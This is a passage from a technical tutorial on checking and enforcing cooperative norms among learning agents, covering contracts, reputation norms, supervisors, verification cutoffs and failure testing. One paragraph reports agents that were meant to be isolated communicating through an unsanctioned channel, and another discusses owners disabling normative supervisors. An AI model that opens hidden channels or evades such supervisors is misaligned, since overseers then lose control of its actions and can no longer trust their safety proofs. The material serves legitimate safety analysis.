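where fitness is the average payoff from using the norm against the current mix of cars. For example, suppose half the cars never give way and half give way to the right. Their fitness values are 0.25 and 0.6, and the average is 0.425. After one update, about 41% never give way and 59% give way to the right.

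As printed, the fitness formula also multiplies each payoff by the norm's own share, so a rare norm scores badly just because it is rare. Under that formula, a newcomer that never gives way would not spread among cars that always do, even though it earns more. The published results show no such effect, so the simulations probably used the standard formula, which weights each payoff only by how common the other car's norm is.

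Morales and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of two crossing roads on a 7-by-7 grid. A car received 0 for a collision, 0.7 for stopping safely and 1 for moving on safely. On average, the system settled after 54 rounds of 200 steps, and it found 64 different games. At junctions where one car had to stop, the cars settled on "give way to the right" in 49% of cases and "give way to the left" in 51%. They settled on these norms because breaking them lowers a car's reward. If everyone gives way to the right, a car that should stop but drives on gets 0 instead of 0.7, and one that should drive on but stops gets 0.7 instead of 1. A car gains by stopping if nobody gives way, and by driving on if everybody does.

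Cars from different simulations can therefore have conflicting norms, as pond agents from different developers can. If the car on the left yields only to cars on its left, and the car on the right yields only to cars on its right, neither stops and they collide.

The results also show that a stable norm can be unsafe. In 40 of the 64 games, a car decides whether to keep its distance from the car in front, which might stop. Driving on has a higher expected reward than stopping whenever the chance of a collision is below 30%. According to the paper's text, cars settled on stopping in 90% of these cases and driving on in 10%, but the paper's table gives the opposite figures. Either way, some populations adopted a norm that allows collisions. To prevent this, the designer would have to raise the reward for stopping safely or check each norm for safety as well as stability.

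The method creates norms only for conflicts that occur in simulation, so it can miss rare conflicts, and its payoffs are estimates. An analyst should therefore treat the result as a candidate and verify it with the model checker.

### Restricting the agents

When the norm is sound but the networks violate it, the developer can make the forbidden actions unavailable to them. Dell'Anna and colleagues call this regimentation, as opposed to sanctioning, in which an agent can still violate the norm but receives a penalty.

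Assured multi-agent reinforcement learning builds the restrictions into training. The analyst makes a small abstract model of the task and uses a model checker to find a joint policy that meets every requirement. That policy determines what each agent may do in each kind of situation. The agents then learn in the full environment but choose only among the permitted actions. El Mqirmi and colleagues followed this general plan to train their flag-collecting agents.

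A normative supervisor, a separate program that contains explicit norms, can do the same job after training. At each step, it reads the state, works out which actions the norms permit, and blocks the rest. A developer can attach a supervisor to a trained network and change the norms without retraining the network. When the norms forbid every available action, the supervisor needs a fallback rule, such as choosing the least serious violation.

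Both methods ensure compliance if the restrictions work as intended, but the analyst must still prove that the norm is effective. Suppose a supervisor blocks pond agents from harvesting at level 1 or out of turn. Two agents whose networks had learned to harvest at every opportunity would now take turns perfectly, while two that had learned always to wait would never harvest. Both pairs comply, but only the first cooperates. The analyst therefore has to build a new model that combines the networks with the supervisor and check the original claim on it. For rules taken from an abstract model, the earlier proof carries over only if the abstract model matches the environment in the ways that matter to the claim.

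The supervisor can also misread the state. When agents misread level 1 and harvested in 1% of the steps spent there, the chance of collapse within 100 steps was 41%. If a supervisor makes the same mistake 1% of the time, independently of the agents, a forbidden harvest gets through once in 10,000 steps at level 1, and the chance of collapse falls to about 0.5%. If the supervisor and the agents rely on the same faulty sensor, they make their mistakes together, and the supervisor may not help at all.

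Restrictions don't remove the incentive to break the norm. An owner whose agent would earn more without the supervisor has a reason to switch the supervisor off, and a rival's agent may never have had a supervisor.

### Binding contracts

A designer can let agents agree to change their own incentives instead of restricting which actions they can take. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a contracting stage before a Markov game. A contract is a schedule of payments between agents that depends on the state and on everyone's actions. The payments always add up to zero, and the contract can also include a payment at signing. One agent proposes a contract, which takes effect only if every agent accepts it. The payments then apply automatically for the rest of the game.

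Christoffersen and colleagues use the Prisoner's Dilemma as an example. Defecting raises a player's reward by 1 whatever the other player does, as in the helping game. Their contract makes a defector transfer 1.5 to the other player, although any amount above 1 would work. They contrast contracts with gifting, which cannot change a game's Nash equilibria. With gifting, agents can hand over reward but cannot commit to doing so beforehand.

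Their theorem states that every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the agents the highest possible total payoff if the contracts let the proposer choose any schedule with payments up to R_max / (1 − γ), where R_max is the largest absolute reward an agent can get in one step. An agent can collect at most this much in the whole game, so a fine of that size cancels any gain from deviating if rewards are never negative. If rewards can be negative, an agent could gain up to twice as much by deviating.

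The theorem also requires that every agent sees the full state and that the contract can depend on everyone's actions. Payments that depend only on states are enough if the next state always shows who departed from the best joint policy. The pond doesn't meet this condition, because a forbidden harvest at level 1 leaves it empty whichever agent did it. For such payments to work there, the state would also have to record who harvested.

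The proof is easiest to follow in the helping game. Without a contract, each player gets 0, and when both help, their payoffs add up to 4, the highest possible total.

1. The other player will reject any contract that leaves it with less than 0. The proposer can therefore get at most 4.
2. A contract can reach this limit. It fines any refusal to help by more than 1 and makes the other player pay 2 at signing. Both then help, and the other player ends with 0 and the proposer with 4.
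3. The other player gains nothing by accepting, so it might reject. But if it did, the proposer could ask for 1.9 or 1.99 instead, and the other player would gain and accept. Since the proposer could always ask for slightly more, it would have no best offer, and an equilibrium requires one. In equilibrium, the other player must therefore accept the demand for 2.
4. The proposer can get 4 only if the total is 4, so both players help.

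The same argument works for any number of agents and states, but the proposer gets the whole benefit. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the payments to make the outcome fairer, though this may reduce the total benefit.

The highest total payoff may not be what a designer means by cooperation. At γ = 0.8, turn-taking in the pond is unstable, but it gives a total of 2.67, compared with 2 for emptying the pond at once. A contract with a fine of 0.2 for forbidden harvests is enough to sustain turn-taking. At γ = 0.7, turn-taking gives only 1.90 and emptying the pond gives the highest total, so a contract that maximises the total would let the stock collapse. A designer who wants to preserve the stock would have to impose the fine of 0.6 from outside.

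The theorem also depends on having a single proposer. Christoffersen and colleagues describe a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the first player keeps the right to propose only while it cooperates and the second defects. The first player can then prefer a contract that maintains this pattern, with a total of −3 per round, even though mutual cooperation would give −2.

### Experiments with contracts

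Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game and three more complex environments. In Cleanup, for example, a contract set a payment for each piece of waste removed. In Harvest, a contract required an agent that took an apple from a sparse area to pay the others. They compared contracts to gifting, separate selfish training, and joint training, in which one central controller chooses everyone's actions.

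Contracts led to full cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma for all three group sizes. In larger groups in Cleanup and Harvest, ordinary training with contracts did badly, probably because agents had to judge contracts before they had learned how to act under them. The researchers therefore developed MOCA, a two-stage method in which agents first practise under random contracts and then learn which ones to propose and accept. MOCA matched or beat joint training in nearly all the complex cases. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where separate training did best because the field was large enough for them to stay out of each other's way.

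These results show that contracts can work in practice, but they are not a direct test of the theorem. Each experiment used a simple, hand-designed family of contracts with one adjustable number, which is far more limited than the theorem requires. Joint training is also an imperfect measure of the best possible total, because the number of joint actions the controller has to search grows exponentially with the size of the group. This is why contracts could beat it. When agents learned which contracts to propose, the training counted the acceptance decisions of only two randomly chosen agents besides the proposer, so in a group of eight it left out five potential vetoes each time.

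### Why a second theorem promises less

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a benchmark for language-model agents, prove a weaker result for four mechanisms. They start with a one-shot game that has a poor Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers. The better outcome can then occur in a subgame-perfect equilibrium under each mechanism:

- Repetition: players cooperate until somebody defects and then defect forever. In the helping game, this works if the chance of another round is at least one third, since defecting gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round.
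- Reputation: players change partners but can see their partners' past interactions, those of their past partners, and so on. They stop cooperating with anyone who has defected against a player in good standing. The chance of another round must again be high enough.
- Mediation: players may let a third party act for them. It cooperates on their behalf if everyone delegates and otherwise plays the poor equilibrium for those who did.
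- Contracts: each player who cooperates collects a payment from every other player. If the payment is large enough, cooperating is best whatever the others do.

Tewolde and colleagues point out that universal defection remains an equilibrium in the social dilemmas they study, even with these mechanisms. With contracts, everyone in this equilibrium rejects the contract and then defects. This seems to contradict the other theorem, that every equilibrium with contracts gives the highest total payoff.

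| | Christoffersen and colleagues | Tewolde and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest total | Some subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the better outcome |
| Who proposes | One fixed agent | Every agent, followed by a vote to choose one contract |
| Response to a contract that benefits everyone | Every agent accepts | Agents may all reject it |

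The assumption about acceptance matters most. A contract needs everyone's consent, so if all the others are going to reject it, an agent gains nothing by accepting. Universal rejection is therefore an equilibrium even when everyone would gain from the contract. This is also true of the game that Christoffersen and colleagues define, since their agents vote simultaneously. The third step of their proof rules out this equilibrium by assuming that an agent accepts whenever the contract would make it better off. That assumption is reasonable for an agent that votes as if its vote were decisive, but subgame perfection alone does not require it.

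Having a single proposer also matters, because that agent can always make the others a slightly better offer. In CoopEval, a proposal must first win a vote. Three or more players could all vote for a useless contract, and no single player could change the winner by voting differently.

When there is a single proposer, having agents vote openly, one at a time, removes the problem. If all the earlier voters have accepted, the last voter's choice decides the outcome, so it accepts any contract that makes it better off. The voter before it can predict this and accepts too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first voter.

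## Whether the proof holds outside the small model

Passing every check shows only that a norm holds in a model, under certain assumptions about that model. Some results still hold when an analyst relaxes these assumptions, and others fail completely. The theorem on reputation norms assumes that all agents see the same labels, but learning agents such as COOPER's each keep their own opinions.

### When agents judge privately

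Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, dropped the assumption of shared labels. In their model, every agent watches every interaction and assigns its own label to the donor. Each observer occasionally assigns the wrong label, independently of the others. Donors act on their own label for the recipient and take the wrong action 3% of the time. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki tested whether a rare agent that always helps, or one that always refuses, would earn more than the agents that follow the norm.

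| Norms | Good donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor helps a bad recipient | Cooperation when wrong labels are rare | Stability against the two deviants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L3 (Simple Standing), L4, L7 | becomes good | varies | about 97%, the highest possible | narrow: b/c between 1 and 2 when errors are very rare |
| L2, L5 | becomes bad | becomes good | about 80% | wider |
| L6 (Stern Judging), L8 | becomes bad | becomes bad | at most 50% | L6 always loses to refusers, L8 does unless b/c is above roughly 5 to 10 |

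The eight norms differ only in the three assessment entries that the earlier analysis left free. With private labels, those entries determine whether cooperation continues.

Stern Judging does badly because disagreements spread. Suppose two observers disagree about a recipient, and a donor helps it. The observer that considers the recipient good approves of the donor, and the other disapproves. They now disagree about the donor too, and the donor will later be a recipient.

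If each observer errs 5% of the time, exactly one of the two errs with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. Such an error creates a disagreement about the donor if they agreed about the recipient, and removes one if they didn't. In the long run, the chance d that two observers disagree about an agent therefore satisfies

d = 0.905d + 0.095(1 − d), so d = 0.5.

The result is the same for any error rate above zero. Two observers then agree only half the time, as they would by chance. Half the population approves of an agent that follows the norm, but half also approves of one that always refuses, because half the observers think any given recipient deserved to be refused. With b = 3 and c = 1, and ignoring failed actions, an agent that follows the norm earns an average of 1 over one turn in each role, while one that always refuses earns 1.5. With shared labels, the agent that follows the norm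 earned 1.9, and no agent that deviated could match it.

Simple Standing stops the spread because everyone considers a donor that helps good, whatever they think of the recipient. But this also protects agents that help everybody. Suppose the error rate is 1%. In about 1% of its turns, an obedient donor mistakes a good recipient for a bad one and refuses, and almost everyone then considers the donor bad. Because observers also make mistakes, the obedient donor receives help about 98% of the time, and it gives help about as often. An agent that always helps receives help 99% of the time. Compared with the obedient donor, it gains 0.01b and loses 0.02c, so it does better whenever b is more than twice c.

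At b = 3 and c = 1, Simple Standing is therefore stable with public labels but unstable with private ones. As unconditional helpers spread, a bad reputation does less harm to an agent, so permanent refusers may also profit.

L2 and L5 lie in between. Disagreements spread when good donors help, as they do under Stern Judging. But when a bad donor helps anyone, every observer judges it good, which removes some of the disagreements.

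The failures in the table are firm, but the passes are weaker than those of the earlier theorem because Fujimoto and Ohtsuki tested only two alternative action rules, while the theorem covered all of them.

Gossip can bring private labels closer to public ones. *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability* (Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos, 2026) models gossip as agents copying one another's opinions before they act. Gossip multiplies the chance of disagreement by e^(−T), where T is the number of gossip rounds divided by the population size. Under Stern Judging with 5% errors, T = 1 would reduce disagreement from 50% to about 5%. This assumes honest gossip, and COOPER agents cooperated much less when they could pass on false opinions.

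### From pairs to groups

Many cooperation problems involve groups larger than the donation game's pairs. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the search for stable norms to a public goods game with three players. Each player may contribute 1 to a pool, which is multiplied by a factor R and divided equally among the three. At R = 2, each contribution therefore gives every player, including the contributor, two thirds.

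A player can now face two good co-players, one good and one bad, or two bad ones. With the player's own label, this makes six contexts. There are 2⁶ = 64 action rules and 2¹² = 4,096 assessment rules, which together make 262,144 norms. Labels are public, and each kind of error occurs 2% of the time. The number of norms that are both cooperative and evolutionarily stable falls as contributing becomes less profitable:

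| R | Stable cooperative norms |
|---|---|
| 2 | 656 |
| 1.5 | 250 |
| 1.1 | 128 |
| 1.02 | 24 |

The 128 norms that remain at R = 1.1 also bring the highest payoffs, more than 91% of the maximum at R = 2. Wei and colleagues summarise their shared rules as "all good, help; one bad, halt". If both co-players are good, contributing earns a good reputation and refusing earns a bad one. If exactly one is bad, a good player refuses and stays good. These rules fix five of the 12 assessment entries and leave the other seven free, which gives 2⁷ = 128 norms.

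When the leading eight are extended to groups, good players should refuse to cooperate even if only one co-player is bad. Refusing only when all co-players are bad would hardly affect what a bad agent earns, because that situation is so rare. In a three-player game with 5% of agents bad, a player meets exactly one bad co-player 9.5% of the time and two only 0.25% of the time. The researchers found the same pattern in groups of four. In much larger groups, refusing because of one bad co-player could prevent a lot of cooperation. With ten players and 5% of agents bad, a player would face exactly one bad co-player about 30% of the time.

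In groups, the final share of good agents can also depend on the starting share. Under 12 of the 128 norms, it can settle at either of two levels, whereas in the pairwise game it settles at one level wherever it starts. Suppose a bad agent can recover only by contributing alongside two good co-players, and observers wrongly assign a bad label 5% of the time and a good one 0.01% of the time. By Wei and colleagues' equations, with no failed actions, about 94% of agents end up good if more than about 5% are good at the start. Below that threshold, only about 0.2% end up good, because bad agents almost never meet two good co-players.

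The norm can pass both earlier checks at the higher level, so the claim also has to state the starting reputations. A designer can remove the lower level by making it easier for bad agents to regain a good reputation. The lower level also disappears if mistaken good labels are about as common as mistaken bad ones, because the mistaken good labels then restart the recovery. Wei and colleagues do not study groups whose members judge privately.

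### From a few agents to any number

Model checkers work with a fixed number of agents, but a norm may have to hold for however many join. In the pond example, if each agent's slip rate stays the same, the chance of collapse within 100 steps is about 0.5% with two agents, 0.8% with three and 1.04% with four. The claim that this chance stays below 1% therefore holds for two or three agents but not for four.

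A cutoff is a number of agents at which checking the claim settles it for every larger number too. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) describes a class of systems where the cutoff is easy to find because it equals the number of agents that the claim names. All agents in these systems are copies of one template. At each step, either one agent changes its own state or all agents take the same action together. The claim must cover every choice of agents and every run, and it may not use the operator "next".

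The proof compares a large system with one that contains only the named agents:

- Take any run of the large system and ignore the unnamed agents. What remains is a possible run of the small system, because an agent that acts alone never affects the others.
- Take any run of the small system and add agents that copy everything agent 1 does. This is a possible run of the large system. The copies need extra steps, which is why the claim cannot refer to the next step.

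The example is a group of robots on separate tracks. Each robot should stop between positions 2 and 4, using a sensor that may be off by one. The claim "a robot that has halted can tell that any other robot is between positions 2 and 4" involves two robots, so a check with two is enough. That check took less than a tenth of a second. A direct check with 90 robots had not finished building its model after an hour, and its result would not have applied to 91 robots.

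The pond does not belong to this class, because an agent that harvests alone changes the stock for everybody. When agents affect each other like this, there may be no group size that already shows all the behaviour of larger groups. For example, a queue of n agents can form only if there are at least n agents. A particular claim about the queue may still have a cutoff, but no algorithm can always find it, because agents can act as memory cells for a computer program. A program that needs 1,000 cells to finish never finishes with 999 agents, so checks on smaller groups all give the same misleading answer. An algorithm that always found the cutoff could decide whether any program stops, which is impossible.

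Felli, Gianola and Montali (2020) report in *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* that earlier methods for two broader classes of system test for a cutoff and give no result if the test fails. Their own method needs no cutoff but handles only safety claims. It works backwards from the bad states, using logical formulas that describe situations with any number of agents. If the search ends without reaching a starting state, the system is safe however many agents it has. They also give a condition on the model's rules that guarantees the search will end.

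In one example, robots attack a position by one of two routes. A cannon blocks one route with a pulse and fires at the other, and each shot destroys at least one robot there but may miss the rest. The cannon always stops a single robot but may not stop two that move together, so a proof for one robot would be badly misleading about larger groups.

These methods don't handle probabilities, so they could prove that a pond never collapses but not that the chance of collapse is below 1%. They also require each agent to be a copy of one of a few templates. An analyst could use an extracted rule as the template, but the extraction error would carry over into the proof.

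### Treating a large population as an average

Mean-field approximation is designed for large populations. The analyst tracks the share of agents in each state, rather than every agent, and calculates one agent's best behaviour against those shares. The reputation theorem similarly assumes that the population is too large for one deviant to matter.

The approximation works because random differences between agents tend to cancel out. If each agent has a one-half probability of being in a given state, the share of agents in that state typically varies by about 5 percentage points with 100 agents and 0.5 points with 10,000. The variation shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents.

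Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, worked out what this means for stability. They take an equilibrium of the mean-field model, give it to N real agents, and ask how much one agent could gain by departing from it. For agents with discount factor γ, the gain is at most of the order of

(1 − γ)⁻³ / √N.

The result has four conditions:

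- All agents face the same rules.
- Only the number of agents in each state matters, not which agents they are.
- A small change in the shares causes only a proportionally small change in rewards and transition probabilities.
- The population's dynamics never push two slightly different sets of shares further apart.

Even then, the number of agents needed can be enormous. At γ = 0.99, the factor (1 − γ)⁻³ is a million. If the formula's unstated constant were 1 and rewards were at most 1 per step, guaranteeing a gain below 1% of the highest possible payoff would require a trillion agents. The real gain may be much smaller than this bound.

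Without the fourth condition, some games provably need very many agents before the possible gain becomes small. Yardim and colleagues construct games in which the gain shrinks no faster than N to the power log₂ γ as the number of agents N grows. At γ = 0.9, halving this lower bound takes about 96 times as many agents. In games with a fixed number of steps H, the possible gain can stay proportional to H unless N is at least of the order of 2ᴴ, which is about a billion agents for 30 steps.

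The pond violates the third condition. At level 1, the stock survives if nobody harvests, but a single harvest empties it. In a population of a million, one harvester changes the share of harvesters by only one millionth but determines whether the stock survives. Mean-field methods are therefore much less suited to norms where one violation can be catastrophic than to problems such as congestion, where each extra car slows the others a little.

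### When some agents disobey

A proof of effectiveness usually assumes that everyone complies. The analyst can instead delete the forbidden actions only for some agents and let the others do anything. Ågotnes and colleagues use this idea in their work on robust normative systems to find out whose compliance is sufficient and whose is necessary. The answer can be a share of the population or a logical condition, such as "agent 1 complies, and so does agent 2 or agent 3".

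In the pond, both agents must obey the norm, because either can empty the pond alone. Other norms work even if some agents disobey. Suppose ten agents share a lake that regrows by 12 fish per step. The norm allows each agent one fish, and nobody can catch more than two. With d disobedient agents, the catch is at most 10 + d, so the stock does not shrink if at most two agents disobey. If a disobedient agent could catch three fish, the limit would be one disobedient agent.

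The number of possible groups of compliant agents doubles with each added agent, so ten agents have 1,024 and thirty have about a billion. Two shortcuts can reduce the number of groups to check. If the claim has to hold on every run, extra compliance only removes runs, so any group that contains a sufficient group is also sufficient. If the agents are interchangeable, the analyst needs to check only one group of each size.

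Tolerating two defectors is less reassuring if agents tend to defect together. Suppose each of the ten agents has a 5% chance of defecting. If they decide independently, the probability that more than two defect is 1.2%. If all ten run the same network and receive the same misleading observation, they may all defect at once, which would raise the probability to 5%. Agents trained together may have the same weaknesses, so the analyst should test for independence before assuming it.

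This kind of robustness concerns only the norm's effectiveness. The lake survives two defectors, but each defector earns twice as much as an obedient agent, so other agents have a reason to defect too.

### Stable norms that learners do not reach

A stability proof does not show that agents will reach the norm by learning, or that learners will stay there despite exploration and mistakes.

The donation game shows the difference. Suppose that only a share x of donors act on reputations, while the rest always help or always refuse. A good reputation is then worth xb instead of b, because only those donors respond to it. With public labels and an assessment error μ, helping a good recipient under Stern Judging pays only if

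(1 − 2μ)xb > c.

For b = 3, c = 1 and μ = 0.05, x, the share of donors who respond to reputations, must be above about 37%. Below that, refusing always yields a higher payoff, and a population that learns from success moves towards universal refusal. Stern Judging is still stable in the sense of the theorem, but the population starts below the threshold.

Pires and colleagues found this kind of trap in simulations. Each of their 100 agents always helps, always refuses, or helps only agents with good reputations. Agents tend to imitate higher earners and sometimes switch strategies at random. A separate reinforcement learner sees a sample of interactions and chooses which of 16 assessment rules the population uses next, with the rate of cooperation as its reward. Helping is very profitable, with b = 10 and c = 1, and the error rate is 1%. By the formula above, only about 10% of donors would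 need to respond to reputations under Stern Judging.

The learner was tested from every possible mix of strategies. It sustained cooperation from only a narrow set of starting mixes when it saw one interaction at a time, and from a larger set when it saw 1,000. Seeing more interactions did not help in populations made up mostly of agents that always help and agents that always refuse. These populations still tended towards refusal, because changing how reputations are assigned has little effect when so few agents respond to them. The learner also had trouble in training, because populations stayed near universal refusal for long periods and gave it little varied experience.

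The study is work in progress. Its population learns by imitation, and only the agent choosing the norms uses reinforcement learning. Networks trained by reinforcement learning may have different thresholds, although COOPER's dependence on its starting opinions also suggests that the starting point matters.

Keeping a norm can be difficult for learners too. Under Simple Standing with public labels, an agent that helps everyone loses only the payoff it gives up by helping the few bad recipients it meets, which is 0.05 per turn as a donor when 5% of agents are bad. Such a small loss may barely affect learning, so random changes could gradually produce more unconditional helpers. If the share of agents that respond to reputations falls below 37%, refusing to help becomes the better choice.

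Designers can start a population well above the threshold, and can stop training once the norm is established.

### How language-model agents behaved

Language-model agents provide another test of whether agents reach an available equilibrium. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models under the four mechanisms described earlier, using four games that included the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game. They told each model to maximise its own points.

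The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers started with equal shares of the six models and repeatedly increased the shares of those that earned more.

| Mechanism | Equal shares of all models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with records of partners and their past partners | 0.23 | not available |
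| Reputation, with the partner's own record only | 0.32 | not available |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost all the time. With the four mechanisms, the results varied widely, even though cooperation can be an equilibrium under each. A proof that a cooperative equilibrium exists is therefore weak evidence of how much a particular group of agents will cooperate.

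Reputation had the weakest effect, and the results do not fit the theory. Norms such as the leading eight use the recipient's reputation to distinguish a justified refusal from an unjustified one, which requires information about past partners. But the language models cooperated less when they had this information. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. They cooperated more when another round was less likely, although the incentive to build a reputation was weaker. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long histories poorly.

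Contracts and mediation require less of the agents, because one good proposal can be enough for the whole group. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. Mediation initially did worse than contracts, partly because GPT-4o and the small model Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator the group had chosen.

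The near-perfect results after selection show that cooperative models can do well under these mechanisms. But selection changed the mix of models, not their behaviour, so the results are not evidence that a model would learn to cooperate. Each combination of models ran only three times, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

In Wei and colleagues' study, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged actions in the three-player game. Given only the basic facts, they approved of contributing and disapproved of refusing in almost every context. This is close to judging by actions alone, which fails the stability test in the pairwise game. When told that refusal can be justified, the models approved of it more often, mainly when both co-players were bad. When exactly one was bad, they approved of it in only a minority of cases. Describing the idea behind the 128 successful norms in a prompt therefore does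 not guarantee that these models follow one of them.

### What the model leaves out

A proof can also fail because agents do something the model leaves out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned channel, which would invalidate any proof that assumed isolation. Stability proofs are especially vulnerable to hidden channels because they usually consider only one agent deviating at a time, and agents that can communicate may gain by deviating together.

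Some methods allow the model to change. Ordinary model checking uses a fixed set of transitions, as Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann (2026) point out in *On Angels and Demons*. They define logics in which somebody can add or remove transitions during a run, within a budget for each step. An analyst could use these logics to check whether an opponent with a given budget can create a path to a bad state. Checking such claims is PSPACE-complete when changes are only additions or only removals. The set of states stays fixed, however, so the check cannot account for an event that no state represents.

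### Assumptions and remedies

| Assumption | What can happen without it | Available remedy |
|---|---|---|
| All agents share one view of each reputation | Under Stern Judging, cooperation falls to 50% or less and refusers profit. Simple Standing keeps cooperation high, but unconditional helpers profit if b is more than twice c. | Keep a public record, allow enough honest gossip, or choose a norm that limits disagreement |
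| Agents interact in pairs | Good players must refuse as soon as one co-player is bad, and some norms have a tipping point | Check the norm from low starting reputations and give bad agents a way to recover |
| The number of agents is fixed | A claim that holds for three agents can fail for four | Use a cutoff if the system has a known one, or a cutoff-free method for safety claims |
| The population behaves like its average | The error can shrink very slowly, and one violation can have a large effect | Check the conditions for the approximation, or model the agents individually |
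| Everyone complies | A single indispensable agent can defeat the norm, and agents may fail together | Check which groups of compliant agents are sufficient, including cases of joint failure |
| Agents already follow the norm and have stopped learning | Learners may never reach the norm, or may drift away from it | Start above the threshold, then freeze the policies or repeat the checks after updates |
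| Agents play the cooperative equilibrium | Cooperation varies widely between mechanisms and models | Check or test the agents that will actually take part |
| The model includes every relevant action and channel | A hidden channel can invalidate the proof | Add known possibilities to the model, allow for changes in its transitions, and enforce isolation |

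## Testing and statistical evidence where proof is out of reach

Many trained agents are too large for the methods described so far. Their networks take in images, keep long memories or deal with hundreds of other agents, so a model checker could not check them in a practical amount of time. An analyst can still run the agents and count how often they violate a norm in the situations tested, but this cannot prove that they never will.

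### What failure-free runs show

Suppose an analyst runs n independent episodes and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p per episode, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the analyst can rule out any rate that would make this chance less than 5%. The borderline rate satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Three hundred clean episodes therefore put the failure rate below about 1%, and a claim of less than 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean episodes.

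A test can easily fail to confirm a true claim. With the rare slips described earlier, the pond has about a 0.5% chance of collapse within 100 steps, so the claim "below 1%" is true, but 300 episodes would all pass without a collapse only about 20% of the time. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n and two raise it to about 6.3/n, so the analyst would need roughly 475 or 630 episodes to support the same claim. The analyst also has to fix the number of episodes in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks good makes the stated confidence too high.

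A low failure rate per episode may still be too high for long use. If the failure rate is exactly 3/n, the next n episodes have a 95% chance of including a failure. To claim less than a 1% chance of any failure in 1,000 episodes of use, the analyst needs about 300,000 test episodes without a failure.

The bound holds only for the starting conditions and co-players that the analyst sampled. Pond agents from different developers could pass a million episodes with their own partners and still fail immediately when paired with each other. If ten developers each supply one agent and any two can meet, there are 45 pairings. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for each pairing would take about 1.35 million episodes in total without a failure.

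A change in starting conditions matters less if its size is known. If no starting situation is more than ten times as common in use as it was in testing, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in testing. There is no such limit for situations that never came up in testing.

### Searching for failures

Random episodes mostly repeat ordinary situations, so researchers also search for starting states that are likely to cause failures. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) presents DisQ, a method for agents trained by Q-learning, in which each agent's network estimates how much reward will follow each available action. Agents that share a reward should expect about the same total, so a large difference between their estimates suggests that their plans are incompatible.

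For a starting state s, let mᵢ(s) be agent i's highest estimate. The gap is the sum of the differences over all pairs of agents:

D(s) = Σ |mᵢ(s) − mⱼ(s)|.

If one agent expects 100 and the other expects 20, the gap is 80. The tester first runs 25 episodes and sets a threshold that about 10% of starting gaps exceed, then runs further episodes only if their starting gap is above the threshold. Computing the gap requires one pass through each network and no simulation.

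Gross and colleagues tested DisQ in four environments. In Simple Spread, two to six agents must cover landmarks without colliding. In Speaker Listener, one agent that cannot move tells another where to go. In Coin Collector, two agents gather coins on a grid, and in Knight Wizard Zombies, a knight fights zombies while a wizard heals it. The agents either shared one network or had separate ones. The researchers added DisQ to random search and to a genetic algorithm, which recombines and alters the starting positions that gave the lowest rewards. They counted an episode as a failure if its reward fell within about the lowest 5% of rewards from random testing.

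The table gives the failure rate among the episodes each method ran, for five of the 16 combinations of environment, team size and training:

| Environment | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener, separate networks | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Simple Spread, two agents, separate networks | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Simple Spread, three agents, shared network | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
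| Coin Collector, separate networks | 5.6% | 5.2% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, separate networks | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 5.5% |

The first row also shows that a failure rate can be interpreted only if we know how the tester chose the starts. The same two agents fail in 5% of random starts and in almost 23% of those chosen by the genetic algorithm with DisQ.

DisQ significantly raised the failure rate of random search in ten of the 16 combinations and lowered it in one. Adding it to the genetic algorithm raised the rate in eight and lowered it in the other eight. DisQ also runs far fewer episodes. In Speaker Listener with separate networks, the genetic algorithm found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes with DisQ and 2,691 in 25,000 without it. DisQ therefore saves time when episodes are slow to simulate, but a tester with plenty of computing power may find more failures without it.

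DisQ made no useful difference in Knight Wizard Zombies, where the agents' starting positions explain only 0.4% of the variation in reward, compared with 7% in two-agent Simple Spread. Between 63% and 85% of the failures in Knight Wizard Zombies showed no large gap at any step. In two-agent Simple Spread with separate networks, 82% of failures showed a large gap at some point, but only 22% showed one at the start. Watching the gap throughout an episode would catch more of these failures, but it would also raise many false alarms, because 38% of the other episodes showed a large gap too. DisQ can also mislead testers when the agents have had too little training for their estimates to be meaningful.

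The method assumes fully cooperative agents with a shared reward, which excludes most of the dilemmas that norms address. In the pond at γ = 0.9, the agent whose turn it is expects 2.79 and the other expects 2.24, although both are following a sound norm, so a gap between them does not indicate a failure. The tester also needs access to the agents' estimates, which a rival company is unlikely to provide.

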